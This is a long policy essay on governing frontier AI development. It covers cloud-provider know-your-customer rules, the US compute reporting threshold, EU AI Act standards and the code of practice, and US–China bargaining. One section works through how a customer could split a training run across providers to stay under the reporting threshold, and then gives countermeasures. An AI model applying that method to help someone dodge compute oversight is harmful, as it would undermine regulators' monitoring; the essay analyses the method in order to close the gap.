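A third standard would protect stored model weights from theft. The provider usually guards the building, isolates customers from one another and runs the firewalls, while the lab controls which of its staff have access. Heim and colleagues judged this division adequate against opportunistic thieves and almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. If a lab keeps copies with several providers, its weights are only as safe as they are with the least secure one, so the standard follows the weakest-link rule. But a lab loses money if someone steals its weights, so it has a reason to avoid careless providers.

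The strictest standard would require providers to refuse computing power to developers that fail a safety standard. Providers cannot judge safety from billing records, so someone else would have to, such as an auditor who issues a certificate that the provider can check. Apple enforced its limit on how long website certificates last similarly, by having its software check their dates.

### A reporting threshold and how to evade it

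President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from its B300 chip. Suppose a B300 can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at training precision and achieves 40 per cent of that in a real training run. It would then perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day.

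10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.16 million chip-days

About 12,900 chips would finish the run in 90 days. In 2024, Heim and colleagues estimated that it would take about 60,000 of the older H100 chips at 34 per cent utilisation.

The order also required companies to declare any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. That takes 40,000 of the newer chips, so a company could complete a reportable run on a cluster less than a third that size.

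If the customer instead rents 12,900 chips from one provider for 45 days, then copies the half-trained model to a second provider and finishes training there, each provider counts 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is half the threshold, so neither files a report.

A rule about speed would catch this customer. If providers had to report anyone who rented enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations within 90 days, each would see 12,900 chips and report the customer. The customer could then use three providers at once, with 4,300 chips at each. That is harder, because the chips must keep exchanging results and the links between providers are much slower than those inside a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises assuming that a single actor may be behind many apparently separate customers. The equivalent in banking is called structuring, where a criminal splits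 a large payment into small ones that the bank need not report.

Splitting a run among providers becomes less practical as the run grows. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs at least 11 providers if each is to stay below the threshold, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. Heim and colleagues therefore favour a threshold slightly above the computing used to train the largest existing models, because a new generation usually needs about ten times as much as the last. Such a threshold has to rise as models grow, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to revise it. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.74 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, this fleet would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. No lab devotes its whole fleet to one run, but a threshold from 2023 would probably now flood a regulator with reports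 on ordinary work.

A regulator can catch customers who split their computing among providers by having every provider report each large customer's chip-hours and adding them up. This works only if the regulator knows when customers with different names have the same owner, so reporting depends on identity checks.

### The American proposal and what became of it

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The Commerce Secretary could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule largely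 as a defence against foreign hackers who work from American clouds. The rule did not cover American customers. Under Biden's executive order on AI, American labs reported their own large training runs, and nobody was responsible for checking those reports against the providers' records.

The trade group i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. That is reasonable for the contents of a model, which the provider cannot see, but it would be a step backwards for the amount of computing, because the provider's bill is better evidence than the customer's word. Other critics objected to the duty to identify every foreign customer, however small, because they thought it would do little against hackers and would hurt privacy and American competitiveness. A scheme limited to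 very large users would avoid most of that harm.

The proposal rested on two executive orders, one on cyberattacks from January 2021 and one on AI from October 2023 (Crowell & Moring, 2024). President Trump revoked the AI order on the day he took office in 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks still had a basis in the 2021 order, which the White House (2025) listed when it renewed the national emergency over cyberattacks and listed again in 2026. But Commerce had published no final rule by February 2026, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists only the proposal.

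Export rules have not filled the gap. On 13 March 2026 BIS withdrew from White House review a rule that would have replaced parts of Biden's framework for exporting AI technology (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). American controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, but a foreign company can still rent them. In June Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to address this. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (Prokerala, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

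Gottheimer says the bill gives companies legal clarity, which would help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit. A provider that would rather keep the customer's business could still choose not to report. The gap was still open in December, when Senator Tom Cotton pressed the Treasury Secretary over Chinese firms' use of data centres, as CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* reports.

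### Whether any one provider is indispensable

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. The market shares below come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Provider | Share of spending | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 per cent | Trains its own models and has invested in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 19 per cent | Trains its own models and has invested in OpenAI |
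| Google | 16 per cent | Owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic |
| Oracle | 4 per cent | Rents chips to labs |
| Alibaba | 4 per cent | Trains its own models |
| SpaceX | 3 per cent | Owns xAI and rents chips to Anthropic and Google |
| Anthropic | 2 per cent | Frontier lab |
| CoreWeave | 2 per cent | Rents chips to labs |

If a know-your-customer standard needed providers with 90 per cent of this market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could each block it alone. Oracle, Alibaba and SpaceX, with about 11 per cent between them, could block it together. But these shares cover every kind of cloud service, and coverage is a poor measure of whether a check works, because one small provider that did not check its customers could host the whole run in the example. The run's 12,900 chips equal about 32,000 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates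 were running at the end of 2025.

Refusing service is different, because a lab that loses a supplier has to replace all the capacity it rented. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though Meta mainly serves itself. If all five refused a lab the size of OpenAI, it would need more than a third of the computing power that everyone else owns, some of which is in China and much of which is already in use. If only one refused, the other four would probably welcome the business. The group is therefore close to indispensable to a lab that rents, but no single member is. Even Google, with roughly a quarter of the total, could not cut off a lab that rents from Amazon and Microsoft.

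The group is also becoming easier to avoid. Newer providers are growing quickly from a small base, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to invest in their own hardware. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Foreign clouds are another alternative, mostly for customers that American providers would turn away. A Chinese lab can use Alibaba from the start, while an American lab is unlikely to move its most valuable model there.

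### Landlords with a stake in the tenant

A provider that has invested in a lab profits when the lab's next model succeeds, so it has a reason to overlook a missing report. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and labs with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

Cloud providers can also have an interest in enforcing a safety standard strictly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX train models that compete with those of their customers. A provider in that position might be eager to enforce the standard against a rival, and it would learn from the reports it collected how much computing the rival was using. An auditor without a stake in either company could decide whether the rival had complied, and the provider could send its records straight to the regulator without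 sharing them with its own AI division.

Google, Meta and SpaceX pose a harder problem because each runs its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and revocable licences. A regulator might also install its own instruments. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power meter outside the operator's control detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs.

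### Leverage over a lab that refuses

In the safety game, a lab complied once the penalty for refusing was slightly more than 1, a quarter of the cost of compliance. A provider can impose a penalty like that without closing the account, by making the lab wait for the newest chips, charging it more or limiting its capacity for training. A threat to close the account is much less believable. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products, which have around a billion users, and few providers would want to answer to those users for cutting off the service.

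Cloud providers have the most leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing but already favour common rules. Meta, the American lab most opposed to such rules, has its own data centres and rents only some extra capacity. Threats from cloud providers would work better on smaller developers, including those that publish open-weight models, and on foreign companies that rent American chips because they cannot buy them.

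Providers also face the safety game. One that turns away a lab loses that income to a competitor, and OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Providers could all agree to refuse the same lab, but they would risk an antitrust suit for boycotting it. Sharing details of customers' training runs would help to catch split runs, but it could also raise competition concerns. The two largest providers, Amazon and Microsoft, have not moved first, as neither signed the September accord.

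Contracts restrict what a single provider can do. Providers can add safety conditions to their terms of service, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but a lab with a long-term contract can hold its provider to the terms already agreed. The provider may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal, when the lab can switch to another provider.

Privacy law limits what providers can report, especially across borders. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and European customers might expect similar legal trouble if American cloud providers reported on them to the US government. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the customer's own government instead, which would share some of the information with the United States. An American law could require providers to check labs and give the providers a defence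 if a customer sued, but the customer's government would still have to agree to share the information.

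## Governments as holdouts and as a way around holdouts

If American cloud providers reported on a French customer to the French government, the U.S. government would learn about it only if France shared the report. A government that can withhold reports like this can also force a standard on companies that reject it, as long as they want to keep selling in its market. China tried this with wireless networks, and the European Union with phone chargers.

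### China's own Wi-Fi security

The first encryption method for Wi-Fi had serious flaws, and in the early 2000s IEEE's engineers were writing a replacement called 802.11i. In 2003 China issued its own standard, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), in which a central server checks both the user's device and the access point. The government announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to support it. Foreign makers would have had to "partner with 1 of 11 Chinese companies" (Ellinger, 2006), some of them possible competitors, because only those companies had access to the standard.

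Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply with the rule, and the US government also objected to the rule. In April 2004 China suspended it indefinitely.

China then sought ISO's approval for WAPI, and in March 2006 national bodies finished voting on WAPI and 802.11i in parallel ballots. InformationWeek reported 22 per cent support for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i, while China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI eight votes out of 25. The two WAPI counts may cover different groups of members, but both are far below the two-thirds that a draft needs.

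China's stated objection to 802.11i was technical. In a later position paper, the China National Body said it would not make 802.11i a national standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". But Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reports that China also wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its companies a competitive edge. According to an IEEE document described by Tech Monitor, WAPI's backers refused to consider anything except full approval of their text, and Chinese regulators walked out of a meeting in Germany in 2005. A delegation worried only about loopholes would probably have discussed how to close them. However, IEEE was promoting the rival standard, and the Chinese group behind WAPI gave a different account. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports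 that the group asked ISO to investigate and claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence. WAPI's rejection stood, and China submitted it again in 2010 but withdrew it the next year.

China's control of its own market got WAPI into products. Lenovo and Huawei were among 22 companies that formed an alliance to promote it, and from 2009 Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhones in China had no Wi-Fi, but the 2010 versions had both Wi-Fi and WAPI. Owners of such phones still had little reason to use WAPI, because homes and cafés already had ordinary Wi-Fi. China's refusal also didn't stop 802.11i, which worked everywhere else and which Chinese factories needed for the laptops they exported.

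### The common charger

The phone charger in the earlier examples has a real counterpart. In 2009, phone makers were selling about 30 kinds of charger in Europe. The European Commission threatened to legislate, and in June ten companies, including Apple, signed a memorandum promising that their phones would work with a common charger based on the micro-USB plug. Other companies joined later.

Apple agreed to the standard but complied by offering an adapter, which the memorandum allowed. It kept its own socket and in 2012 replaced it with another of its own, Lightning. The agreement still reduced the number of charger types from about 30 to three, but it could not remove the last few. The memorandum lapsed, and in 2018 the industry offered a new one that would again have let companies keep their own connectors. The Commission thought this inadequate and proposed a law in 2021.

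Apple argued that requiring one connector would stifle innovation and turn a huge number of existing cables into waste. The European Parliament passed the law in October 2022 by 602 votes to 13. It requires a USB-C socket on phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices sold in the EU since 28 December 2024, and on laptops since April 2026. Later in October 2022, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said the company would have to comply. Apple released the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline.

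Apple's argument about innovation has some merit, because a company with a better plug must now persuade the Commission before it can sell devices in Europe with only that plug. The law reduces this problem by letting the Commission update the cited USB standards to newer editions, as it did in 2023, and by exempting devices that charge only wirelessly.

The EU could impose USB-C more easily than China could impose WAPI because the standard was open and Apple already used it in its laptops and some tablets. Apple did not have to share designs with a rival, and its sales in Europe were worth far more than its fees from Lightning accessories. Even so, Apple kept its own connector for the 13 years between the memorandum and the law.

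### Why the AI Act needs standards

The EU's AI Act states many of its duties in general terms. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding duties. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, at its own expense and risk.

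The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and originally set a deadline of April 2025 (European Parliament Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). That left 23 months, but an international standard takes about three years on average. Lawmakers also didn't finish the Act until 2024, so for the first year the committee was drafting for a law that could still change. In 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders", and that editing, the Commission's assessment, consultations and votes remained. In June the Commission moved the deadline to August, and the committee missed that one too.

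The committee had drawn an unusually wide membership of companies, academics and civil society groups, which improves the standards but slows the work. No public account identifies a company that deliberately blocked the drafts. But a late standard hurts a law in the same way as a refused one, because companies have to meet the law's duties without the detail the standard would have provided.

### Speeding up the committee

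On 30 September 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later, their technical boards decided that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, the committee would publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. The target was the last quarter of 2026.

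Skipping the vote removes a stage at which opponents could delay a draft, but it also removes the chance to correct a fault before companies start to rely on the text. If a laboratory reported an overheating charger during the enquiry, for example, the standard might still be published with the fault in it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

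By then the faster process had produced one harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC announced in July that it had published EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that AI providers must run (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert). Its public enquiry had begun in late 2025, so even this standard took nearly a year to go from enquiry to legal effect. The others were still under development in October. At the same pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 would gain legal effect around December 2027, when companies need it.

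Companies need it then because European Union lawmakers postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
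| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and speeding up the committees would not change that.

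### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*, lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies by writing "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. Two conditions must hold. First, the Commission must have asked for a standard and the request must have failed, because the bodies refused it, missed the deadline, did not follow its terms or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Second, there must be no published standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period.

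The bodies have missed their deadlines, but the second condition is hard to meet as long as they can point to drafts that are nearly ready, so a committee can be late and still keep its role. The Commission must also consult an advisory forum and submit its text to a committee of member states, so the fallback has veto players of its own. Once a harmonised standard appears, the Commission must repeal any specifications that overlap with it. A company may use another method if it can justify that the result is at least equivalent.

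When the standards ran late, the Commission asked lawmakers for more time instead of using Article 41, and the Omnibus lists common specifications as late too.

The Article 41 fallback is not yet available for the models that frontier labs make. It covers them only after the Commission has requested a standard, and according to the European Parliament Research Service the Commission had not done so by October 2026. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor the Commission can yet produce a text that gives a frontier lab the presumption of compliance.

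### The code of practice

The Commission points those labs to a code of practice instead. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies commented on the drafts but did not have to agree on the final text, and each then decided whether to sign.

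The European Commission's list of signatories to its AI Code includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and TechInformed reports that it criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese companies were on the list. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta complained the rules would hold back new products and called European policy misguided.

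Meta is a holdout from the code but still has to obey the Act. Any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses "systemic risk" under the Act, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators presume systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. xAI must likewise show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

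The Omnibus deferred none of this, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider of these models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum would be about $4.9 billion.

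Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses must prove compliance some other way and faces a greater risk if the proof fails. Most large American labs chose to sign, and Meta's refusal did not weaken the code for the others. Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the White House accord, which has no legal force. The accord's promises may have suited them less, but the more obvious difference is that the code is backed by a law that penalises companies for ignoring the subject.

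### How far a European law can reach

Apple changed its connector everywhere because making two versions of each phone would have been expensive. An AI company can withhold a model from one region much more cheaply. In 2024 Meta released its first models that could process images but withheld them from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A lab could do the same with a model that might fail a European safety test.

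Such a withdrawal protects Europeans from the product's everyday errors, though they also lose the product. It does much less against deliberate misuse, because someone attacking a hospital in Lyon can work from anywhere. The EU's leverage over that danger depends on how much income a lab would lose by leaving. A company that sells subscriptions and computing services to European businesses would lose a lot, while a developer that gives its models away would lose less.

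Rules on how a lab works are harder to confine to one region. If a lab has to improve its security to protect the model it sells in Europe, it will probably protect the same weights everywhere.

### Washington

Whether the United States is an indispensable holdout depends on what a standard requires. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises to a binding federal safety law, and it criticised the European code, saying the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. Neither position stopped the labs from agreeing to audits or signing the code. An audit standard therefore does not need Washington's support, although that support would bring in companies that refuse.

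The US government is close to indispensable for release testing because no one else can stop an American company from releasing a model in America. States have tried to fill some of the gap. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require them to pass a test. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government can obstruct this workaround as well as decline to act itself.

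A joint slowdown requires federal action, because only the federal government can remove the antitrust risk. Failing to legislate therefore blocks a standard that most of the companies concerned say they want.

The government also has several veto players, and one committee chairman can hold up a bill, as happened with the chip bills. The president can sometimes act faster than Congress, for instance by sponsoring voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. Advocates of pacing may do better to ask for that before asking for a new agency. His sponsorship would not bind Meta, but it would let the other labs find out whether they could agree.

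### Beijing

China accepts controls on AI in principle. Since 2023 its regulators have required security assessments for many public chatbots before release, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Its likely objection to pacing is about who sets the pace. Chinese labs are some months behind American ones, so a slowdown that everyone observed equally would preserve the American lead. Amodei's plan, in which democratic countries agree first and approach authoritarian ones last, gives Beijing a further reason to see the terms as written by others. Its complaint in 2025 that Nvidia's chips might contain backdoors suggests it would distrust an American design for verifying compliance.

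Audits of American labs and location checks on exported chips do not require China's consent, but any slowdown longer than the American lead over China does. The terms China might accept can be thought of as a winset. Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is six months, that Washington would accept a treaty that left at least three, and that Beijing would accept one that cut the lead to four or less. A treaty that left a lead of between three and four months would then satisfy both. If Washington insisted on keeping all six months, no treaty would satisfy both. In practice, each government has good reason to hide the terms it would accept.

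The United States and China could also trade over computing power. Export controls slow Chinese labs without Beijing's agreement, and Washington could offer to relax them as part of a treaty. It would be dangerous for Washington if China took the chips and then broke the agreement, so verification would have to come first. Inspectors would also have to visit American data centres, and the US government would be the holdout if it refused, because Beijing has as little reason to trust American reports as Washington has to trust Chinese ones.

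Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI as much as Amodei does. If so, the size of the lead matters less, since a great enough shared danger can stop a race. But each side would have to see what the other was doing, and neither government has agreed to that.

### What others can do without them

ISO and IEC can publish AI standards even if the American and Chinese delegations vote no, because each country has one vote and two votes cannot defeat a draft unless few other countries vote. In 2023 their joint committee on AI, SC 42, published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible for risks and how to review them. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

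A certificate of this kind is useful to business customers, but it shows only that a company has a process for dealing with risk, and the company decides much of what counts as acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test for whether a model can help make a pathogen. The EU needed something more specific even for quality management, because its law covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, while an ISO management standard starts from the organisation's own objectives. An international committee that takes three years to write a standard would also struggle to write tests for models that labs replace every few months. It could more easily standardise the parts that change slowly, such as how an auditor documents a test or what an incident report contains.

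Government AI institutes can work faster. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, launched a network of these institutes. Several institutes in the network have tested the same model and compared results, which helps to show whether a finding depends on the tester. Britain's institute also tests some American models before release, with the labs' agreement. If the United States withdrew, the remaining members could still develop methods and test any model already on sale. They could also download and test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission.

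The institutes could not insist on seeing a model early, because access depends on the lab's goodwill. The EU has more power over models on its market, since the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission does not need the US government's consent to do this. Its power would be more useful if the institutes had already agreed on methods that it could use, and institutes in other countries could then rely on its results.

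### Does a legal fallback discourage agreement?

Some people in industry worry that companies will stop compromising in committees if they know the government may write the rules anyway. Sending engineers to a committee for three years is expensive. A company that expects the European Commission to write the rules could save that money and lobby the Commission instead, particularly if it thinks officials know less than its rivals' engineers. The committee would then lose the experts it needs, and the Commission's rules would replace a better standard that the committee could have written.

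The opposite argument is that companies compromise because they fear what will happen if they don't. The phone makers signed their 2009 memorandum under threat of a law, and most of them kept to it. Progress faded when the threat did, and the industry's 2018 offer still protected the last holdouts. The companies that signed the European code also already faced legal duties. The American complaint that Brussels was forcing companies to sign implies that the incentive was strong.

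Both arguments can be right, because a fallback can make delay more or less profitable for a company, depending on its terms. Suppose following a harmonised standard would cost a provider of high-risk systems €9 million a year. If there is no standard and lawmakers postpone the provider's duties by 16 months, as they did in the Omnibus, the provider saves €12 million. If the Commission instead imposes a cruder specification on the original date, and following it costs €12 million a year, the provider pays €4 million more over those 16 months than it would have under the standard. Only the second fallback gives the provider a reason to help the committee finish the standard.

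So far the AI Act has worked more like the first case. The delay was probably not deliberate, and starting enforcement without standards would have punished companies that had done nothing wrong, including small ones without lawyers. But companies now know that a late standard can postpone a law. Lawmakers could make delay less effective by having the Commission prepare common specifications while the committee works, ready for use if the committee misses its date. Drafting both would cost more, and some experts would have to work on both. Article 41 would also need to change, because it currently makes the Commission wait until there is no prospect of a standard.

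The Commission can start sooner for frontier models. Article 41 does not stop it from requesting a standard now, with a deadline, and using the safety chapter of the code as the first draft. The labs that signed the code would then be arguing over a text they have already accepted, and Meta would have a reason to send engineers to the committee.
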